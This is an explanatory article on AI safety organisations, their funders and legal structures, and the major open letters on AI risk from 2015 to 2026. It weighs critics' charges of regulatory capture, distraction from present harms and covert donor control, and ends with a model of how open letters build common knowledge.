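# Open letters and new charities as tactics of AI safety organisations, and the charge of political manoeuvring

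## What AI safety organisations are, and the two tactics in dispute

AI safety organisations are non-profits whose main purpose is to reduce severe or catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Their staff study how AI systems go wrong, train newcomers to work on the problem, and press companies and governments to limit the technology. Two of their practices have attracted persistent criticism. They publish open letters, signed by well-known people, that call for pauses, limits or regulation, and their funders set up further charities to do research, train policy staff and campaign. Critics on the left, on the right and in the technology industry see these practices as a coordinated influence campaign, though they disagree about whom it serves. The organisers see them as ordinary advocacy about a danger that too few people were working on.

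The dangers that concern AI safety organisations include biological weapons and cyberattacks made easier by AI, as well as extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills humanity or permanently takes away its control over its future. Critics often contrast these with present harms, the damage AI systems already do through discrimination, surveillance, fraud or the exploitation of workers. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff connect this contrast to two communities with different histories. AI ethics drew on older work in engineering and computing ethics, and its members concentrate on bias, transparency and power. AI safety grew out of an internet subculture and a handful of private donors. The two communities share many concerns, including independent auditing and job losses, and Campos and Schiff warn that the labels misdescribe many people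 in both.

The safety side began with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute originally planned to build human-level AI sooner, but by 2005 it was working on the risk that such an AI might be lethal. In the 2010s effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good, brought in new leaders and a lot of money. Campos and Schiff also record the field's close ties to the companies it worries about. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to Peter Thiel, who became their first investor. The field's largest funder gave $30 million to OpenAI. Dario Amodei led safety work at OpenAI before leaving to start a rival, Anthropic. People inside the field still argue about whether these ties gave it influence over safety or merely sped up the race to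 build advanced AI.

### The main actors

The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others set up the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014, and it has organised several of the best-known open letters on AI. Elon Musk paid for its first research grants. Its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who made a very large gift in 2021. According to FLI's *Finances* page, Buterin has no role in its decisions, and the institute takes no money from governments, big technology companies or companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. FLI also funds other charities, which received $26.7 million of the $46.2 million it spent in 2025.

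Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in San Francisco in 2022. It is best known for its one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk, but its *About us* page puts research and field-building ahead of advocacy. CAIS also runs a computing cluster that supports about 20 research laboratories.

Encode is a small advocacy group that works mostly on legislation. Sneha Revanur started it in 2020, while still in high school. It formally sponsored SB 53, the California law that requires developers of the most capable models to be open about their safety measures. FLI is among its donors. Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at the top AI companies.

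Campos and Schiff describe AI safety as an "elite-led project", unlike the mass movements over climate or animal welfare. PauseAI is the main attempt to change that. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started it in 2023 to win a halt to training AI systems above a stated level of capability. PauseAI's *Legal Information* page describes it as a Dutch foundation with charitable status and an unpaid board. It remains small. In a funding appeal, PauseAI said 300 people attended a London protest, which it called the largest on AI safety to date, and warned that its money would last only until October 2026.

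Most of the field's money comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving (2025) dates its work on AI safety to 2015. AI is one of about a dozen causes it supports, alongside malaria vaccines and the welfare of farm animals. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports a total of over $1 billion for all causes in 2025, with $157 million for technical AI safety research alone. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a tally on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants that year at about $400 million, against $60 million for the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy. The bulletin's figures are its compiler's best guesses from public information, but Coefficient Giving would remain the largest funder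 even if they were off by a good deal.

Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is smaller and awards grants by an unusual procedure. A panel of "recommenders" estimates how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant, Tallinn decides how far to defer to each recommender, and software turns the two sets of judgements into grants, which Tallinn can still adjust. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended funding, including $516,000 for Encode, $289,000 for CAIS, $772,000 for the lobbying arm of CAIS and $311,000 for SaferAI. Siméon Campos founded SaferAI, so the history by Campos and Schiff is partly an insider's account. Nine of the twelve recommenders agreed to publish their names. Tallinn also sits on FLI's board.

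### Open letters before AI

An open letter is a short text addressed to companies or governments but published for everyone to read. Its influence comes from its named signatories, because a reader who cannot judge the argument can still see that a physicist or a former minister was willing to sign it.

The model for open letters by scientists is the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented to reporters in London on 9 July 1955. It had eleven signatories, nine of them already Nobel laureates, and Albert Einstein had signed it days before his death. The manifesto warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully. It also led to the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 when the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet in Pugwash, Nova Scotia.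 The conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. One signatory of the manifesto, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was a prominent communist, and in 1961 the staff of a US Senate subcommittee published an analysis describing the conferences as a vehicle for Soviet influence. Scientists had therefore written a letter about extinction, formed a new organisation with a rich patron and been accused of hidden direction some sixty years before the first AI letters.

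There was more reason to be suspicious of the Oregon Petition. In 1998 the chemist Arthur Robinson circulated a petition urging the US government to reject the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty on greenhouse gases. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote the covering letter, and the mailing included an article laid out to look like a paper in the academy's journal. The academy publicly dissociated itself from the petition. Robinson's institute eventually counted more than 31,000 signatures, which opponents of the treaty cited as proof that scientists were divided. But anyone with a bachelor's degree in a scientific subject could sign, and few of the signatories had studied the climate, so the total was very weak evidence of what the relevant experts thought.

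### What the law allows, and what it makes public

Most of the organisations above are American, and under American law the rules on political spending depend on the spender's legal form. A 501(c)(3), named after a section of the tax code, is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. Gifts to a 501(c)(4), or social welfare group, are not deductible, but the group has more freedom to spend on politics. A super PAC is a political committee that exists to spend money on elections. The other two entries in the table are arrangements for moving money through a charity.

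| Form | Lobbying | Elections | What the public can learn about donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) public charity | Within limits; at most $1 million a year for a charity that opts for the spending test | No support for or opposition to candidates | No names; the annual return shows income, top salaries and grants made |
| 501(c)(4) social welfare group | Unlimited, if it serves the group's purpose | Some, but not as the primary activity | Usually no names, except for gifts meant for election advertising |
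| Super PAC | Not its function | Unlimited spending, but no coordination of advertising with candidates | The name of everyone who gives more than $200 a year |
| Donor-advised fund | The host charity's limits apply | None | The host's grants, but not whose account paid for them |
| Fiscal sponsorship | The sponsor's limits apply | None, if the sponsor is a charity | No names; the project's money sits inside the sponsor's return |

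A donor-advised fund is an account at a host charity. The donor takes the tax deduction when the money goes in and recommends grants later. Legally the host is the giver, so a recipient's books may show only the host's name. In fiscal sponsorship, an existing charity receives money on behalf of a project that has no tax-exempt status of its own, and takes responsibility for how it is spent. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists the "receiving charity" beside every grant. For $1.6 million to the AI Policy Institute, a polling and advocacy group, it lists The Hack Foundation, which is better known for its coding clubs for teenagers. This arrangement is routine administration, and the funder published it, though someone who saw the payment only in a tax return might suspect concealment.

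Groups that want both tax-deductible donations and freedom to lobby often set up two organisations. CAIS is a 501(c)(3) charity, according to its donation page, *Center for AI Safety*, and the separate Center for AI Safety Action Fund is a 501(c)(4) for policy work. HIC, a campaign that Vael Gates founded in January 2026 to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 election, also has both kinds of organisation, and its charity supports public education and volunteer training. Charities can usually publish open letters because lobbying, for tax purposes, roughly means taking a position on specific legislation. An organisation that uses a letter to ask companies to stop, or to warn of a danger without endorsing a bill, is usually not lobbying under that definition.

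An organisation can meet all its legal duties without its accounts identifying the original donor. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 report that one donor accounts for 99% of revenue, and a later note records a $45.2 million grant from the Lightcone Foundation, a related non-profit whose board includes FLI's executive director. The accounts do not show whose fortune the money came from. FLI's website explains that part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment, which covered most of the year's spending, so the foundation presumably holds that money.

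Dark money is political spending whose original donors the public cannot identify. It often arises when one type of organisation funds another. A super PAC must name its donors, but if a donor is a 501(c)(4), the filing may show only the group's name and not the group's own donors.

### Capture, astroturf and ordinary advocacy

Regulatory capture occurs when rules meant to restrain an industry come to serve its established firms. In the classic account, published in 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that firms seek regulation because the state can do things for them that they cannot do alone, such as keeping competitors out. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Regulation must repeatedly favour the industry over the public, and the industry must have intended that result and worked for it. The requirement of intent matters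 because large firms can bear the cost of almost any safety rule more easily than small ones. If that advantage were enough, nearly all safety regulation would count as capture.

Astroturf is a campaign made to look like a spontaneous citizens' movement while its sponsors direct it or conceal their role. For example, the electricity company Entergy wanted the New Orleans city council to approve a gas-fired power plant. At hearings in 2017 and 2018, supporters in matching T-shirts filled the seats. Some were actors. A subcontractor of Entergy's public relations firm had paid them, typically $60 to attend and $200 to speak, and told them to keep quiet about it. Entergy denied knowing of the payments, but the council's investigators concluded that it knew or should have known, and the council fined it $5 million.

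For comparison, in 2011 Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, pledged $50 million to the Sierra Club's campaign to close American coal plants, at a public event beside one such plant. One very rich man's money changed the scale of the campaign. This was still ordinary advocacy, however lopsided, because everybody knew whose money it was and what it was for.

The same campaign also includes a case that is harder to classify. In 2012 the club admitted that from 2007 to 2010 it had taken more than $25 million from the natural gas industry, mostly from the head of Chesapeake Energy. Gas competes with coal, so the club had hidden a donor with a commercial stake in its success. But "astroturf" is the wrong word, because the club's members were real and had opposed coal before the money arrived. In all of these disputes, the size of a gift matters less than whether outsiders could see who gave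 it and what the donor stood to gain.

### The three charges

One of the three charges critics make against AI safety organisations is that their tactics serve AI companies. On this view, warnings about all-powerful machines advertise the product, and strict rules would protect the few firms able to comply with them from competition. This is an accusation of regulatory capture, and judging it requires knowing what the companies wanted and what the rules did.

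Another charge, common among AI ethics researchers and on the left, is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. The charge depends on the testable assumption that attention is scarce, so that a headline or an hour of a legislator's time spent on one danger is lost to the other.

The remaining charge is that a few donors covertly direct the whole effort through charities that only look independent of one another. Many who make this charge believe the donors want to stifle the AI industry, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the tactics serve AI companies. Control and concealment also need separate evidence, because a funder can dictate what recipients do while publishing every grant, or hide its grants without directing the recipients.

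## The main open letters on AI, 2015 to 2026

Critics who make these charges usually have particular letters in mind. Eight texts matter most, and FLI organised five of them. Over eleven years the demands moved from research to a pause, then to a prohibition, and most recently to the tools that a slowdown would need. Academics dominated the early lists of signatories, but by 2026 trade unions and evangelical leaders had signed one letter alongside Steve Bannon, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed another.

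| Date | Text and organiser | Demand | Early signatories | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Research priorities letter (FLI) | More research on safe and beneficial AI | Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk | Over 150 at launch |
| January 2017 | Asilomar principles (FLI) | 23 principles for research and policy | Demis Hassabis, Yann LeCun | Several thousand in later years |
| March 2023 | Pause letter (FLI) | Six months without training anything stronger than GPT-4 | Yoshua Bengio, Musk | 31,810 in August 2026 |
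| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk (CAIS) | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman | Over 350 at launch |
| June 2024 | "Right to warn" letter (AI company staff) | Freedom for employees to raise concerns | Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton | 13 |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence (FLI) | Prohibition until two conditions hold | Hinton, Bannon, Susan Rice | 134,015 in August 2026 |
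| March 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration (FLI and coalition) | 33 principles, including the 2025 prohibition | Bannon, Rice, Ralph Nader | 908 people and 313 organisations later in 2026 |
| July 2026 | Pacing the Frontier (Guidelight AI Standards and Encode) | US support for tools to pace AI development | Dario Amodei, Jakub Pachocki | 1,134 on 28 July, 1,386 by 19 September |

### Research and principles, 2015 to 2017

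FLI was less than a year old when it held its first conference, in Puerto Rico in early January 2015, and circulated a draft letter among the guests. It published the letter on 12 January as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The letter was four paragraphs long and did not call for a halt to any work. An attached twelve-page research agenda sorted the problems into verification (did the engineers build the system correctly?), validity (did they build the right system?), security, and control (if they built it wrongly, can they still fix it?).

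The first 150 or so signatories included Hawking, Musk, the founders of DeepMind, Peter Norvig of Google and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Hawking and Musk, the two most famous, also sat on FLI's scientific advisory board. Tegmark wanted a text that could be signed both by people who feared superintelligent machines and by people such as Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who thought one-sided press coverage was giving the field a bad name and who did sign the letter.

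Two years later FLI gathered researchers at the Asilomar conference centre in California and had them vote on a list of principles. FLI kept the 23 that at least 90% of the participants supported, on subjects from research funding to an arms race in autonomous weapons. Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, signed them, as did Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook. One principle was that advanced AI might profoundly change the history of life on Earth and that people should plan for it with matching care. FLI quoted that principle in the opening paragraph of its 2023 pause letter, using a general statement that researchers had agreed to in 2017 to support a demand they had never made.

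### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the same month. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include every major developer. If the companies did not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the six months, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors, strict enough to make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other research and the use of products already on sale could continue.

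In the letter, FLI also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic material, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. These proposals to governments got much less attention than the pause. FLI published a fuller set of policy recommendations on 12 April.

It was hard to define which systems were "more powerful than GPT-4". *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested measuring power by the total computation used in a training run, and pausing runs above some threshold. But OpenAI had declined to publish how much computation GPT-4 had taken, so outsiders could not have said with any confidence which planned systems would exceed it, let alone checked that nobody was training one.

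FLI's staff wrote the letter and consulted Russell, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several AI non-profits. According to the same FAQs, the other signatories did not help draft it and learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign. The first signatories included Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the politician Andrew Yang and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that employees of DeepMind and Microsoft signed, but nobody from OpenAI did.

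#### False signatures and second thoughts

The letter's page is dated 22 March, but most people first saw it on 28 or 29 March, and by then the list of signatories already included false names. FLI had sent the text out under embargo, but somebody shared it on social media too soon. Impersonators then signed as Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as the Chinese president Xi Jinping, and as LeCun, by then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun's signature was more plausible than Xi's, since he had signed the Asilomar principles, and he had to disown it publicly.

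FLI removed the false names and stopped displaying new ones while it caught up on checking. It told Vice that it had verified the signatories "through direct communication". In its FAQs of 31 March, it gave a narrower assurance, that everyone at the top of the list was genuine. On the letter's page, FLI still invites anyone listed by mistake to send a correction. The prominent signatures are therefore reliable, but the accuracy of the rest depends partly on people noticing that somebody has used their name.

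Press reports also described signatories as walking back their support, but the examples Vice gave were milder than that. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, told Reuters that the letter was imperfect but had the right spirit. Mostaque wrote that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea, although the letter had "some interesting things" in it. Neither man was withdrawing his name. Still, Mostaque was publicly doubting the only thing the letter asked companies to do at once, which is a good reason not to read each signature as agreement with the whole text. FLI conceded in its FAQs that not all signatories agreed with it "a hundred percent".

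#### How many people signed

Published signature counts for the pause letter differ widely. In the launch week, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, from Mila, the Quebec research institute Bengio founded, put the number in the hundreds. Vice put it above 30,000. Both may have been right, because FLI had frozen the public list while people kept filling in the form. FLI's FAQs counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors that week, but didn't give the size of the companies or the professors' subjects. A year later, FLI's co-founder Anthony Aguirre still wrote of more than 30,000 signatories in *The Pause Letter* (2024), and in August 2026 the counter on the letter's page stood at 31,810.

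A figure of over 50,000 also circulates for the 2023 letter, but 31,810 is the better figure. The larger number more likely comes from a mix-up with FLI's later statement on superintelligence, which also concerns a halt, than from a tally of unchecked submissions. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter gave "over 50,000 signatories" for that later statement.

The disputed number of signatures on the pause letter is poor evidence of expert opinion, like the Oregon Petition's total, because anyone could fill in the form. But the letter did show that some leading AI researchers, above all Bengio and Russell, were willing to call for a halt in public.

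FLI later published smaller letters with partners. In October 2023 it joined Encode, then called Encode Justice, in asking for three American policies to address present and future harms. In February 2024 it joined The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other senior figures, in urging governments to take a longer view of climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. That letter received 2,672 signatures.

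### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. It calls on the world to treat the prevention of human extinction by AI as "a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. It sets no deadline, proposes no policy and has no addressee. Its stated purposes are to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks and to create common knowledge of how many experts share that concern.

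The sentence proposed no remedy, so people could sign it even if they disagreed about what to do. That brought in people who had not signed the March pause letter. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google. Time contrasted the list with the March letter's, which had lacked the most powerful people at the AI companies, and singled out Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott, the Google vice president James Manyika and OpenAI's Sutskever. Musk, the best-known signatory in March, did not sign.

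CAIS had evidently learned from FLI's trouble. Before the launch, it built a system that sent a confirmation message to each person's work email address and counted the signature only after the person responded. It also printed only names that met a standard of prominence, because it thought a list with no obscure names would carry more authority. These checks slowed the process. Some of the confirmation emails were too easy to overlook, and CAIS had to redesign them while a backlog of names waited for publication.

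CAIS's one-sentence statement had a much shorter list of signatories than FLI's pause letter. *Pause Advocacy*, a page on an unofficial wiki about the field, puts the number at more than 350, about a hundredth of the pause letter's total. CAIS chose which names to print and FLI mostly did not, so the difference in length doesn't show how much support each had.

### The "right to warn" letter of June 2024

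On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two people from Google DeepMind, one of whom had also worked at Anthropic, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on their own website, without the backing of an institute. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough, because these cover illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them were not yet subject to any law.

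They asked AI companies to accept four principles. A company should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and should not punish critics by withholding any "vested economic benefit". It should set up an anonymous channel for staff to raise concerns about risk with its board, regulators and a suitable independent body. It should allow open criticism as long as trade secrets are protected. It should not retaliate against employees who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

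The phrase about vested benefits referred to OpenAI's exit agreements. Journalists had reported a few weeks earlier that, under these agreements, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the letter's signatories, had refused to sign such an agreement.

New York Post (2024) named Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler among the eleven from OpenAI. The Hill reported that six of the thirteen signatories withheld their names. Anonymous signatures are usually weak evidence because readers cannot check them. Here the anonymity illustrated the letter's complaint, and the seven named signatories put their reputations behind the text. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter as outsiders.

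### The call to prohibit superintelligence, October 2025

By 2025 organisers were paying close attention to how a text's wording would affect the number of signatures. That September a coalition led by the French Center for AI Safety issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on international limits for AI by the end of 2026. The drafters hesitated over the word "extinction" and left it out of the central message because they judged that it would keep most heads of state and organisations from signing. They referred instead to the loss of meaningful human control.

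The following month, FLI published a blunter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it.

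The superintelligence statement made a larger demand than the 2023 letter, which asked for a pause of at least six months on any system more powerful than GPT-4. The proposed prohibition has no end date, though it would not apply to most AI, including many systems more powerful than GPT-4. FLI did not say who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus or the public had agreed. A scientist who doubts that superintelligence can ever be safe can read the statement as a permanent ban, while someone more hopeful can read it as a demand for proof of safety before development goes ahead.

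The initial signatories came from a much wider range of backgrounds than before. Bengio, Hinton and Wozniak signed, as did the entrepreneur Richard Branson, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and five Nobel laureates. FLI also had signatories from both sides of American politics, including Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

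*Pause Advocacy* gives more than 700 signatories, which roughly matches the prominent group with which FLI launched the statement. Members of the public could also sign, and they soon far outnumbered that group. The total had passed 50,000 when the Center for AI Safety reported on the statement, and it stood at 134,015 in August 2026, more than four times the figure for the pause letter. As in 2023, the total measures how many members of the public FLI could reach and persuade, not the balance of opinion among AI researchers.

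### The Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026

FLI next tried writing a text with the groups it wanted as allies. Participants drafted the Pro-Human AI Declaration at several in-person workshops and ratified it at a meeting in New Orleans held from 26 to 28 January (Future of Life Institute, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026). The coalition announced it on 4 March. Most signatories of the 2023 pause letter, by contrast, had seen only the finished text.

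This process produced a long document. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles under five headings: human control, concentration of power, the human experience, liberty, and the responsibility of companies. It repeats the previous October's prohibition on superintelligence almost word for word. It also includes demands with little connection to extinction. Chatbots should be tested before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts. AI companies should get no government bailouts, and AI systems should not have legal personhood. Executives should face criminal penalties if they are responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children. Another principle, headed "No Regulatory Capture", prohibits AI companies from having undue influence over the rules that govern them.

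*"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), FLI's announcement, listed the endorsers at the launch. The labour endorsers were the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions. The religious endorsers were the Congress of Christian Leaders, the G20 Interfaith Forum Association and Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, was also on the list. Bannon, Beck and Rice signed again, joined by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Meredith Whittaker, who heads the foundation behind the messaging service Signal.

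Not every endorser agreed with every word of the Principles. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute published a supplement in which it supported "the spirit of the Principles" and affirmed the five headings, but added that work is an essential part of human dignity and that nobody should concede that the adoption of AI is inevitable. It also listed eight policies, starting with stronger labour rights and wider collective bargaining. These are long-standing union aims, and the institute's decision to set them out separately is evidence that the unions did not simply lend their names to FLI's programme.

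FLI restricted the list to organisations and "prominent individuals", and asked them to use an institutional email address if possible so that it could check their identities. It directed everyone else to the mailing list of Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign on which it planned to spend up to $8 million. The launch announcement mentioned more than 100 individual endorsers beyond those it named. Later in 2026 the declaration's page listed 908 people and 313 organisations. The coalition opposed a "race to replace" humans, but one of the four people the page displayed by name was Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division.

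FLI also published polling with the text. In a survey of 1,004 likely American voters, 80% preferred human control with strong oversight, while 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. The survey also found that 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. The respondents came from web panels and FLI was promoting the principles it tested, so the exact percentages warrant some caution, though an eight-to-one margin would be hard to produce by wording alone.

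### Pacing the Frontier, July 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published their own statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. The companies believe they may be close to building AI systems that can do AI research. The statement warns that if this happens, progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and society might need to buy time. It adds that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that there is no way to slow everyone down together.

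The signatories therefore make a single request, that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would allow the world to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not specify the tools. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that companies want government to provide a way to verify that a slowdown is really happening and that the same rules bind everyone. The request does not require anyone to slow down now and is modest compared with FLI's prohibition, although it comes from people who could help to carry out a slowdown themselves.

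Two groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, organised the statement, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The letter had most of its signatures on the first day because it had already circulated inside the companies. That evening a GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), saved the list with 1,134 entries in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*. By 2 August the programmer Simon Willison was quoting a total of 1,324, and by 19 September *Pacing the Frontier* showed 1,386. Totals in the press differ because the list grew, not because of a dispute like the one over the pause letter.

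Of the 1,134 entries on the first day, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By contrast, none of OpenAI's staff had signed the pause letter, and only eleven of its current or former employees had signed the 2024 letter. Ziegler, one of those eleven, signed again in 2026 as an employee of Anthropic. The organisers listed senior signatories first: Amodei, several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google.

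Most employees did not sign, so the letter cannot be described as a statement by the workforce as a whole. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a calculation by the researcher Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatures from each company by the number of staff LinkedIn showed for it. He got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. The LinkedIn totals cover all staff, including recruiters and salespeople, so these figures understate support among researchers if, as seems likely, the organisers concentrated on technical and senior staff.

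Nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories, 267 people, were anonymous and are listed only by employer. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) described the signatories as verified, but outsiders cannot check this for the anonymous ones. This makes little difference to the letter's weight, because 867 signatories are named. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon reported signing with a real name, which the organisers replaced with the pseudonym because they thought it was "cooler".

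OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the statement, but in at least one case a company and its staff took different positions. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* pointed out that Zhao, of Meta, signed on the same day that the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' talk was full of "doom". Only days earlier, Meta had joined other firms in a letter supporting open models.

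The signatories also disagreed about how far to go. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Yet Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned AI at OpenAI, supported the statement and wrote that the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Zvi Mowshowitz thought the wording masterly because it let people sign whether or not they thought the time to slow down had come. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went through the statement clause by clause and called it "softpedaling". He thought phrases such as "emerging risks" allowed readers to think of hacking incidents while some signatories were thinking of the end of humanity.

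Sutskever, who had signed the Asilomar principles in 2017 and the CAIS statement in 2023, also signed this letter. He wrote that the effort would work only if it was international, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

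## Why organisers publish open letters, and what the letters achieved

When FLI published the pause letter in March 2023, its president, Max Tegmark, did not expect anyone to pause. Six months later he told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he thought many people were anxious about AI but kept quiet for fear of looking like Luddites, and that he wanted them to feel safe discussing a slowdown. He told The Guardian (2023) that many company leaders privately wanted a pause, but that none could stop alone while rivals carried on.

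Many signatories described the goal in much the same way in the spring of 2023, before anyone knew how governments would respond. This matters because an organiser who names the goal afterwards can pick one that has already been met.

### From the draft to the lawmaker

An organiser starts with a text short enough for people with different views to accept, because every extra claim gives somebody a reason to refuse. Even single words raised this problem in the 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would have preferred it to say that society may need the option to "stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with every word of Soares's version but still defended the drafters, because "stop" would have lost them many signatures.

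Organisers then recruit signatories privately. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that FLI personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry weeks before it released the pause letter. This spares the first signatories the risk of standing alone. It also gives journalists a list of names on the day of publication, so they can report who signed without having to settle whether the argument is right. Some signatories counted on this attention. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, disliked the pause letter's request but saw from the main names on it that it might have public impact.

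Campaigners then take the list to lawmakers. A legislator who asks whether software might escape human control risks sounding eccentric, but less so once a thousand experts have signed a letter raising the same worry. Tegmark told Albergotti that politicians suddenly felt comfortable asking such questions. A reader who commented on Mowshowitz's post, and who sometimes talks to policymakers, made a similar point about the 2026 letter. Officials know they cannot tell which technical issues matter, the reader wrote, so credible public signals give them cover to act. That is one anonymous person's impression, but it describes how a list of names could affect someone who never reads the argument.

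### Common knowledge

The theory behind the list of names is based on common knowledge. A worry is common knowledge in a group when each person knows that the others share it, knows that the others know this too, and so on. Without common knowledge, people who all share a worry may each stay silent because they think nobody else agrees.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 employees and 60 of them privately think the work is going too fast. They differ in how many others they want to see speak up before they do.

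| Employees | When they will speak publicly |
|---|---|
| 5 | Always |
| 25 | If at least 20 colleagues do |
| 30 | If at least 30 colleagues do |
| 40 | Never, because they are not worried |

If left alone, only five people speak. The 25 who would speak after 20 others see only five critics, so they stay silent, and so do the 30. A visitor would guess that 5% of the staff are worried, but 60% are.

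Now an organiser approaches people privately and promises to publish their names only if at least 30 sign. Each of the 25 can accept, since their name will appear only alongside at least 29 others. With the original five they make 30, so the organiser publishes the letter. The last 30 employees see those names and add their own. There are now 60 public critics instead of five, although nobody has changed their mind about AI.

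Everyone can see a public list and knows that everyone else can see it too. If the company had instead surveyed its staff and emailed each worried employee the result in confidence, each would have learned that 60 people shared the worry, but not whether the other 59 had learned it too, and so could not have counted on them to speak.

The outcome also depends on how many colleagues people want alongside them before they sign. If the 25 would sign only with 35 others, 30 names would not be enough, and the organiser would have to persuade at least six of the more cautious employees before launch. This is a good reason to circulate a letter quietly first, as the *Pacing the Frontier* organisers did inside the AI companies.

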